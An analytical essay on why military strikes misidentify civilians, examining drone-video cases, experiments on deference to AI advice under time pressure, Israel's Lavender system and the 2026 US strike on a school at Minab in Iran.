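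Israel's military prosecutors closed the case without charges in 2015, and Israel's High Court rejected the families' petition in 2022. Krebs examined the state's filings in that court. Israeli forces had relied on the drone's video to make sure that no civilians were present, but the state argued that nobody could have identified the figures as children from it. A military expert agreed that this would have been very difficult. The attorney general accepted that people on the ground could easily see that they were children. If the state and the attorney general were both right, watching the video for longer might not have helped much.

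One naval intelligence officer thought the video did show the figures' age. He said that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling" these were adults. Krebs points out that the boys were running in a scattered way and that running on a beach is little evidence of military training. The officer's expectations may have filled in what the video didn't show. The same seems to have happened in an Israeli strike in 2009, when a commander mistook firewood in a grainy drone image for rocket launchers and 21 members of the Samouni family died.

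After the first missile hit the compound, the drone operators asked over the radio where its boundary was, because they were worried about hitting civilians on the beach. Krebs found no sign that anyone answered before the second missile. Even a short pause would have given someone time to say that the boys had left the compound, though it might not have revealed their ages.

### Words that travel with the picture

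People who cannot see a drone's video, or have no time to study it, depend on how others describe it. In Uruzgan the Americans called the passengers "military-aged males" and the three vehicles travelling together a "convoy". McHale wanted to abolish the first label because it had come to imply hostility. The helicopter crews, who had no access to the video, heard a description even further from the facts. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal label that contained the words "troops in contact". By the time his request reached the crews, they understood that soldiers were already fighting, and they took off believing they were going to rescue friendly troops.

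Early descriptions can also change how people interpret a later picture. In Kunduz, the gunship's crew had at one point found the right building, a short distance from the hospital. They asked for a better description of the target and heard that it had an arch-shaped gate. They saw a covered gate at the hospital, discussed whether it counted as arch-shaped, and wrongly decided that the hospital was the target, with more confidence than they had before checking.

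Krebs attributes some of these mistakes to the way video draws people's attention. She cites an experiment by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods in which people made simulated decisions under pressure, using a continuous aerial image along with spoken and written reports. Participants trusted the image more than the reports, and nearly all of them missed important changes that only the reports mentioned. In another experiment, Oron-Gilad and Parmet added video from a robotic vehicle to the equipment people used on a patrol. Those with the video were slower to orient themselves and to respond to threats. Both results fit the Kabul strike, where people followed a car on screen and disregarded a written report. But the experiments examined how people divide their attention between video and other information, and they do not show what happens as people watch for longer.

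Krebs's own evidence comes from four investigations, which she chose because misread video had contributed to civilian deaths. She acknowledges that they cannot show how often the video leads to mistakes or prevents them. She does not argue that forces would do better without aerial video.

Hijazi, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare*, found very little research on how drone crews make decisions, but surveys of US crews suggest that watching screens for hours also causes fatigue and boredom. Tired crews may miss a child who appears for a few seconds. Boredom is a poor explanation for the errors at Uruzgan, though, because that crew was excited and searched hard for weapons.

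### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen in central Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its route with the Israeli military. An Israeli military inquiry, which published its main findings four days later, said that drone operators had watched the charity's lorries on their way to a warehouse and had seen a gunman on one of them. When the cars left the warehouse, officers assumed that gunmen were inside. An operator thought that someone getting into a car was carrying a gun, but the object was probably a bag.

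The operators had about an hour to watch the convoy, but the three strikes came within about five minutes of each other. Passengers who survived the first strike moved to another car, which the drone then hit. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the camera could not pick it up in the dark. The people directing the attack had not received the details of the agreed route. The inquiry blamed mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and breaches of the military's own procedures, and the military dismissed two officers.

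Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal who reviewed the case for the Australian government, reported that locally hired armed guards had been with the convoy. The operators may therefore have identified the first gunman correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from his presence. A sharper picture of his rifle would only have strengthened their suspicion. They needed to know who had hired him and whose cars these were, and other parts of the Israeli military already had some of that information.

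| Strike | Time under observation | Why observers first thought the target hostile | What came just before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza beach, 2014 | Moments | Intelligence about the compound | Figures ran into the compound |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | About an hour | A gunman on a lorry | The cars left a warehouse |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Almost 4 hours | Intercepted messages and the vehicles' location | The commander feared encirclement |
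| Kabul, 2021 | About 8 hours | A warning about a white Corolla | The car entered a courtyard |

In all four cases, the suspicion came from something other than a clear view of the people who died. Observers watched for anywhere from moments to eight hours, but each time they formed their belief early and acted on it after something in the scene changed.

### Lewis's comparison of drones and jets

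Four investigated mistakes, like the air-defence accidents, cannot show whether watching for longer usually helps, and larger sets of incidents are better evidence. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, has spent years studying civilian casualties for the American military. In his reviews of US operations in Afghanistan, the two main causes of civilian harm were misidentification and attacking a real enemy without noticing civilians nearby.

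Lewis also used classified records to compare drone strikes with strikes by conventional aircraft in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011. The drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties, a figure that Geographical Imaginations also cites. Drones can generally stay over a target much longer than jets, so if watching time were the main protection against mistakes, drone strikes would be expected to cause civilian casualties less often.

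However, the comparison does not show that watching for a long time causes mistakes. Drone crews and jet pilots may have had different kinds of targets, and a drone crew attacking an individual in a village takes different risks from a pilot bombing a firing position. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who wrote about the finding in 2013, thought that jet crews' better training in avoiding civilian casualties might help to explain it. A figure for each strike also leaves out the times a drone crew watched and then held fire. The safest conclusion is that the ability to watch for hours did not make drone strikes safer than other air strikes that year.

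Lewis also found evidence for patience. Civilian casualties fell as US commanders in Afghanistan demanded more restraint, and he found no sign that American losses rose as a result. Besides making troops wait, the new rules limited air strikes on houses and encouraged alternatives to attack, so the fall in casualties is evidence for restraint as a whole rather than for waiting alone.

### When does watching longer help?

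Those who think that more time prevents errors can argue that the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes were both hurried at the end, even though they followed hours of watching. In the last hours in Uruzgan, the analysts realised that the convoy was driving away from the troops, and a lawyer saw no reason to attack. Another half-hour might have been enough for the headquarters to stop and search the vehicles. In Kabul, a short delay might have revealed the children, and waiting until the next day would have shown whether Ahmadi was going to attack the airport.

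Others think that when a crew holds a fixed belief, more time only adds confidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a crew at first thinks a convoy is as likely to be civilian as hostile. Over several hours the crew sees ten things, such as a prayer stop, a detour and a repair, each equally common among travellers and fighters. The odds should stay even, but if the crew treats each observation as 1.5 times as likely to come from fighters, the odds that the convoy is hostile rise to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. The drift diffusion model represents such biased evidence as drift in the wrong direction.

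Now suppose an image analyst sees a small child, and that such a sighting is 50 times as likely among travellers as among fighters. That should bring the odds back almost to even. But if the commander hears only of a "possible adolescent", and treats this as twice as likely among travellers, he will still be about 97 per cent sure that the convoy is hostile. One strong piece of contrary evidence can offset hours of weak, misread evidence, provided that nobody makes it sound weaker when passing it on.

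Waiting therefore helps most when the crew would soon see evidence against a mistaken belief, and when the person who decides will hear about it. If a suspected bomber parks at home and goes to bed, that is some evidence against a warning of an attack that day. But if the crew thinks an unarmed man is hiding a weapon, seeing no weapon does not contradict that belief, however long they watch. In Uruzgan, contradictory evidence appeared, but it reached people in Florida and Kandahar rather than the commander at Khod. On the Gaza beach, the camera might never have shown such evidence.

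How people use the time also matters. The Uruzgan crew looked for weapons for more than three hours, and could always suppose that the weapons were out of sight. Stopping and searching the vehicles would have shown within minutes whether they carried weapons, although it would have endangered the searchers if the passengers had been fighters. The strike cell in Kabul had eight hours to ask who owned the Corolla.

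## Do hurried people defer to a machine's identification?

The crews over Uruzgan and Kabul got their first idea of a target from other people's reports. Software now often supplies that first idea, as when Maven draws a yellow box around something in a satellite image. The person who checks the box can show automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. They can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

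The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had been trained to trust its system, so the shootdown is a fairly clear case of automation bias. The *Gettysburg* crew's trust in faulty transponder equipment is a subtler case. Kahn and colleagues offer the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but they rely on the unsupported story that Aegis had recognised the airliner.

A low rate of automation bias does not imply a low rate of algorithm aversion. An operator who always ignores the machine will never show automation bias, but will reject its advice even when it is right. Experimenters therefore have to give both right and wrong advice, and record what people thought before they received it. Including a human adviser also helps, since people defer to each other as well as to machines.

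### West Point cadets and unfamiliar aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The cadets learned to look at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail, and practised on five aircraft with no time limit. They then classified ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

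After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

The comparison group was 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education. They had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The main analysis covers only the trials with AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

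| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials analysed. The AI was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that counts only the trials with wrong advice, which is the main reason they are about twice as high. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge of AI and trust in it. Its 95 per cent intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

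Even these rates understate how often people gave way when the AI wrongly contradicted them, because they include cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. If people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, cadets gave way in about 11 per cent of such disagreements and the public in about 35 per cent. But the public did barely better than chance in practice, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

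The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted as aversion every trial in which someone received correct advice and did not change their answer, which appears to include trials where the answer was already correct. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have included correct advice, so the 229 trials counted as aversion would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of it. But the cadets could identify 77 per cent of the practice aircraft unaided, so their first answers in most of these trials were probably correct and did not need changing. The researchers accept that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. The figures therefore do not reliably support their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

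The difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public looks real, but its cause is uncertain. It may come from military training or from the kind of student West Point admits. The two groups also answered three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But trust in an AI's advice might depend on it, and by 2025 many students had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. The cadets were warier of AI, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that it is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

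Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The researchers regard this as a sign of good judgement. It would be in most settings, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

The study does not isolate the effect of haste, because everyone had a deadline in the main task and the results do not separate the 7-second trials from the 10-second ones. It shows that people working under short deadlines can reject most of a machine's wrong advice when they can check it, but not whether they would have rejected more with more time.

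### Less time to look at a face

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people in the United States pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again, with no time limit on either answer. The system was right about 72 of the 78 pairs (92.3 per cent), and the experimenters had told participants how accurate it was.

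| Time to look | Right before advice | Right after advice | Halfway between person and system | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 78.9% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 14.8% |

The system helped most when people had the least time to look, and they also changed more of their answers. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried participants had made more mistakes to begin with, so the system's answers differed from theirs more often. The extra changes therefore don't by themselves show that haste made people more trusting.

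The fourth column of the table is a check on this. Someone who tossed a coin to settle every disagreement with the system would, on average, score halfway between their own accuracy and the system's. Participants came within half a percentage point of that score at every speed. They seem to have given the system about the same weight whether or not they were hurried, and the hurried ones simply made more errors for it to correct. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reaches a similar conclusion about how people combine a machine's judgement with their own.

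Averaging is a poor strategy when one source is much more accurate than the other. A participant who copied the system every time would have scored 92.3 per cent. Participants overruled it so often that they lost far more accuracy by rejecting its correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. Across the experiment, they changed 1,513 answers to match the system when it was right and 138 when it was wrong.

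Those 138 changes still matter, because the usual reason for having a person approve a machine's identification is to catch its errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44 per cent of its original level after two seconds of looking, 45 per cent after five and 31 per cent after ten. This suggests that a longer look helped people resist wrong advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. In an earlier experiment with easier faces, the same team saw a similar pattern but no significant effects.

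Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's decision. A radar operator can usually look again, so they could avoid some of these mistakes by using the time to check.

### Pathologists with a countdown

Most people in the face-matching experiment were probably amateurs, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

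The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI with the formula

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

where *I* is the person's own earlier estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one. Someone who first said 20 per cent, saw the AI say 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

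People replaced a right answer with a wrong one that agreed with the AI equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in both conditions. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold used in DNA sequencing. But when people made these switches, their final estimates were worse under the countdown, missing the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19.

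Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about such images, and the same person might easily give a different estimate two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

Earlier experiments do not settle the question either. According to Rosbach and colleagues, one team found in 2008 that people relied more on automation when time was short, while another later found that they relied on it less. One reason for the difference may be that an aid takes time to read. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which people under time pressure examined X-rays less thoroughly when they had an automated aid. This is more worrying than a change in trust, because a person who stops searching has no evidence of their own to check the machine's answer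 against.

Most of these experiments may also underestimate how much a machine influences a hurried crew. The cadets and the face matchers gave an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven often sees the software's label first. In the drift diffusion model, such a label would act like a briefing and so influence a hurried analyst more than a patient one. The pathologists did see the AI's estimate before giving their second answer, and their reliance on it rose with the countdown, as the model would predict.

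### Giving way without a deadline

People can defer heavily to a machine when nobody is hurrying them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 students and the other with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could take as long as they liked to say which symbol it had carried.

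To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. After participants gave an initial answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
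| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 points in one experiment and 24 in the other. Over all the rounds it fell by about half as much, which is still a large loss given that the robot's advice contained no information.

Participants might have noticed that the advice was worthless from how often the robot disagreed with them. The students were wrong in about 28 per cent of rounds, so a perfect adviser would have contradicted them three or four times out of 12. The robot contradicted them six times. But they never learned which answers were right, so they could not tell whether the robot was bad at the task or they were. The online participants rated the robot as better at it than themselves. The robot's humanlike manner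 made little difference, since people gave way in 65 per cent of disagreements even when a plain machine displayed the advice in a text box.

These reversal rates are far higher than the cadets', partly because they count only cases where the AI disagreed with the person. Cadets could also check the AI's answer against the aircraft, whereas people in the drone simulation could no longer see the symbol and had only an uncertain memory of it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not meant to resemble real military identification, and it is better evidence about self-doubt than about perception.

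In both experiments, people who deferred to the machine had started out less confident, at about 50 on a 100-point scale, than those who kept their own answer, at about 66. Likewise, when the system was wrong, the face matchers switched to its answer in 33 per cent of the trials where they had been guessing, but in only 7 per cent of those where they had felt certain. Haste probably increases deference mainly by making people less accurate and less sure of what they saw. If so, a blurred image should have much the same effect, even on an operator who has hours to study it.

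Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with the human. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The human swayed cadets about as easily as the robot did, though the dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors.

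### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest experiment with military personnel points towards algorithm aversion. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the software's recommendations reduced the aversion.

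This sample is better than students for predicting what soldiers will do, and the result weakens the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But refusing a strike that would kill many bystanders may show reluctance to kill them rather than distrust of software. Refusal shows aversion to the algorithm only if the same people would have accepted the recommendation from a human analyst, and even then it is a mistake only if the recommendation was right.

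The results also concern the stakes, the interface and people's own predispositions rather than haste. A soldier who is wary of each recommendation in a survey might be less wary in a real campaign, after seeing hundreds of recommendations, most of which may have been sound. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people followed more wrong advice from an aid that was consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varied.

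### When following the machine reduces errors

Whether an operator should defer depends on how accurate the operator would be alone. In the drift diffusion example, the hurried operator was wrong 18.2 per cent of the time and the patient one 4.7 per cent. If both always followed an aid that was wrong 7.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the face recognition system, the hurried operator would make fewer than half as many errors as before, but the patient operator would make two-thirds more.

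An aid's error rate for one group of targets can be much higher than its average. Suppose a fault stops a warship from receiving transponder replies from one direction, and 100 of every 1,000 aircraft come from there, nearly all of them friendly. The aid relies on transponders, so it misidentifies 60 of these 100 aircraft, but only 18 of the other 900. Its overall error rate is still 7.8 per cent. The operators use other evidence and are equally accurate in every direction.

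| Errors per 1,000 aircraft | 900 from other directions | 100 from the faulty direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried operator alone | 164 | 18 | 182 |
| Patient operator alone | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Always following the aid | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Hurried operator giving way in a random half of disagreements | 91 | 39 | 130 |
| Hurried operator following the aid except in the faulty direction | 18 | 18 | 36 |

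For the hurried operator, following the aid everywhere prevents 104 errors overall but more than triples errors in the faulty direction, where most of the victims would be friendly. Deferring to it half the time, roughly as the face matchers did, prevents only half as many errors and still doubles those in the faulty direction. The hurried operator does best by following the aid everywhere except in that direction, and then makes fewer errors than the patient operator working alone.

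Whether a hurried operator should follow the aid everywhere also depends on how common the difficult targets are. If more than about 28 per cent of the aircraft came from the faulty direction, the operator would do better to ignore the aid altogether. Faults can raise that share suddenly. On the night the *Gettysburg* fired at two returning jets, problems with its data link and transponder equipment could have affected many friendly aircraft at once, so the equipment's record on ordinary nights would have been a poor guide to its reliability that night.

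To know when to overrule the aid, the operator has to know about its fault and remember that the fault applies to the aircraft on the screen. Hurried operators make more errors of their own, so the aid is more useful to them on average, but they also have less time to check whether it is likely to misidentify a particular aircraft.

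## What happens when targets are approved in large numbers?

A staff officer who has to approve 1,000 buildings before a war starts is short of time because the list is long, not because any of the buildings poses an immediate threat. Caution is also less risky for the officer than for an air-defence crew, who may die if they hold fire against a real missile. The officer loses very little by dropping a doubtful warehouse from the list, and can usually put it back the next day. Pressure to approve many targets ought therefore to make reviewers quicker to set aside the ones they doubt, but reviewers working through a long list have few reasons to doubt any particular entry.

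### How a reviewer can be sure without looking

A reviewer starts from a label that another person, or software, has already attached to each target on the list. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 980 are still military and 20 no longer are. A reviewer who knows roughly how accurate the list is will be 98 per cent sure of every entry before opening its file. That is more certainty than the patient operator in the drift diffusion example needed. The reviewer could therefore approve all 1,000 targets without reading the files and honestly claim to be reasonably certain of each one, but the force would then attack 20 places that are no longer military.

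Experience is unlikely to correct this habit. If 2 per cent of the entries are wrong, a reviewer has an even chance of approving 34 in a row without encountering an error, and may never hear about the errors they did approve.

Time pressure probably makes review worse by discouraging people from looking for new evidence. Reading the existing file and agreeing with it takes seconds, while finding a recent satellite image or searching for a building's name takes minutes. A hurried reviewer can still complete every step on the form while checking only that the paperwork is in order.

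Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose a list has 20 bad entries. If three people in turn each catch half of the bad entries that reach them, two or three remain. If all three rely on the same old file, the second and third will probably miss whatever the first one missed, and closer to ten will remain.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about rapid approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a sample check had found the software wrong about 10 per cent of the time and that the army nevertheless let officers adopt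 its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was a man.

Checking that a target was male would have caught some mistakes, since the armed groups' fighters were men. It could not catch the mistake when Lavender had marked a male civilian, for example because he shared a fighter's name or was using a fighter's old phone.

One person reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would need about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take almost 6,200 hours, which 50 officers working 12 hours a day could finish in a little over ten days. If Abraham's sources were right, the army was short of review time largely because of how many people it assigned to the work and how soon it wanted the names.

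The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a later 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and conclude that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. This reasonably corrects the idea that software was choosing whom to kill, but it doesn't rule out very short reviews. A commander who accepts less confidence about junior fighters also allows officers to approve them as targets on less evidence, which takes less time to read. In the drift diffusion model, the commander has lowered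 the decision threshold for all of those officers.

Neither side has published records of how long the reviews took. Accepting a name, locating the man and approving a bomb for the building he is in are separate steps, and it is unclear how much of this work the 20 seconds covered. Officers may have taken longer over the later steps. The figure could be accurate for some officers, in some weeks, and for low-ranking suspects, but wrong for the campaign as a whole. The military's denial is also weak, because it mostly describes what the rules required and gives little evidence of what officers working through long lists did. The number of people who died because of a wrong label is unknown.

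### The school at Minab

More is known about the US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, although most of the information comes from anonymous officials. On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds as parents were arriving to take their children home.

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

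The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* uses satellite images to show that the school had been walled off by 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016. The table combines these dates with later reporting.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base inside one compound |
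| 2015–16 | Builders wall off the school and add separate entrances |
| 2017–18 | A play area, painted walls and a football pitch become visible from above |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them outside the main target database |
| Before the war | Commanders bypass warnings that old entries need checking |
| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit the school |

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which gathers intelligence for the US military, keeps the main database of potential targets. The database holds thousands of them, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping the information current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that responsibility for Minab probably lay with either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the people doing the work.

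The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than Iran's navy, which President Trump then made a main target of the war. When priorities change this suddenly, the targets at the top of a strike list can be the ones with the most neglected files.

Accounts of the entry differ. One of The Washington Post's sources said the military had listed the school building as a factory and approved it for attack. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the military had confused the two. Bloomberg's sources later said military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In all these accounts, the mistake was made long before anyone fired, but some doubt remains about whether the planners were wrong about what the building was or had confused it with something nearby.

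### The analyst's note and the bypassed warnings

In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review of the strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised it for a partisan newsletter. The investigation found that an analyst had spotted the changes at the school as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN source who said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. The two reports may describe the same episode.

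If the report about the analyst is right, someone in the US government had noticed the changes almost seven years before the attack, when there was no war and no deadline. As in the Uruzgan case, evidence against an attack existed but did not reach the people who made the decision.

Three sources told CNN that senior officials had also received more general alerts that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the software that staff used to develop targets. Two of the sources said that commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

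Nobody has said publicly how many entries carried such a warning, which makes the decision harder to judge. If only a few dozen did, analysts could have checked them in a day or two. If most of the list did, commanders could not have used the warnings to tell the school from hundreds of old entries that were still accurate, and heeding them would have meant postponing much of the opening attack. An old entry may still be correct, since most naval bases stay naval bases. Commanders who skip the check will therefore usually avoid a mistake, which may make skipping it seem safer than it is.

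Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that people often worked with outdated images. But he said the first images and intelligence on a target are "just the start", and he called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

### Did the software or the staff fail?

Bloomberg's sources named outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline of Erfan's summary, in which the Pentagon blames AI, is therefore misleading. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System had included the school's site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

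Erfan adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. The staff at Central Command seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that a person or a system had already checked. This would be automation bias, though the experiments on aircraft and faces tested how people respond to wrong advice rather than to a missing alert.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company later added features for rechecking the intelligence behind a target and flagging inconsistencies that people had missed. The change suggests that software could have done more checking than Maven did in February, though it doesn't prove that the company was at fault.

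The staff cuts affected a different check, the Pentagon teams whose job was to know where civilians were and to warn planners about schools and hospitals. According to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026), Central Command's team had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one, and a centre that supported all the regional commands had gone from over thirty to seven. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist had looked at the Minab site before the attack. A specialist might have missed the school too, especially with only the database entry to go on, but would have been looking for civilians rather than confirming a military target.

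An earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), drew on former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign. They said that Central Command had probably put the compound on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers also scrutinised. Human analysts had then failed to notice the new walls in satellite images, find public information about the school, or add it to the database. Even a search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school.

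Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software can take in far more information than an analyst. That may be true of software that compares old and new images of every target. But by his own account, the military usually had human reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and send any with anomalies for comparison by computer vision. The software that could have revealed the walls would therefore have examined the site only after a reviewer flagged it, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to flag it.

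The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources, whom Albergotti interviewed within three weeks of the strike, mainly explained how the wrong label got into the database and stayed there. Bloomberg's sources explained why nobody removed it in February 2026. People probably made the original mistake, years before Maven could have had any part in it. Reliance on Maven may then have made others less likely to find it. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation, so their account of the February failure deserves more weight. However, nobody can check that account against the Pentagon's findings until the Pentagon publishes them.

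CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are harder to reconcile. In one, software flagged the intelligence as old and commanders went ahead. In the other, staff relied on software that flagged no problem. Both could be true if the warnings concerned only the age of the entries, or if one group of officers bypassed the warnings and a later group saw a list without them. In the second case, the bypass would have done more damage than a single skipped check, because later reviewers would have taken the lack of warnings as evidence that the targets were sound.

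### Where the haste was

The school at Minab was a fixed building on a target list, and the US chose when the war would start, so nobody had to identify it in seconds. Staff were in a hurry to verify their targets, but that pressure differs from what the crew of the *Vincennes* faced, even if the resulting mistake looks similar.

Analysts had about ten years to correct the entry, nearly all of them in peacetime, so haste explains at most why the error was missed at the last chance to find it. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Erfan reports that an order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Planners also added hundreds of new locations before the war, though The Washington Post could not establish whether the school was one of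 them. Three people who knew the vetting process told the newspaper that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have had updated checks.

The missing check need not have taken long. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare a building with a recent satellite image and search for its name. Checking 1,000 targets would then take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour day for 14 people. Working 12-hour days, Central Command's civilian-harm team could have done it in a day and a half at its former strength of ten, while its one remaining member would have needed two weeks. The ten minutes is a guess, and the team probably never had the job of checking every target. But the example suggests that time was short at Minab partly because there were too few staff.

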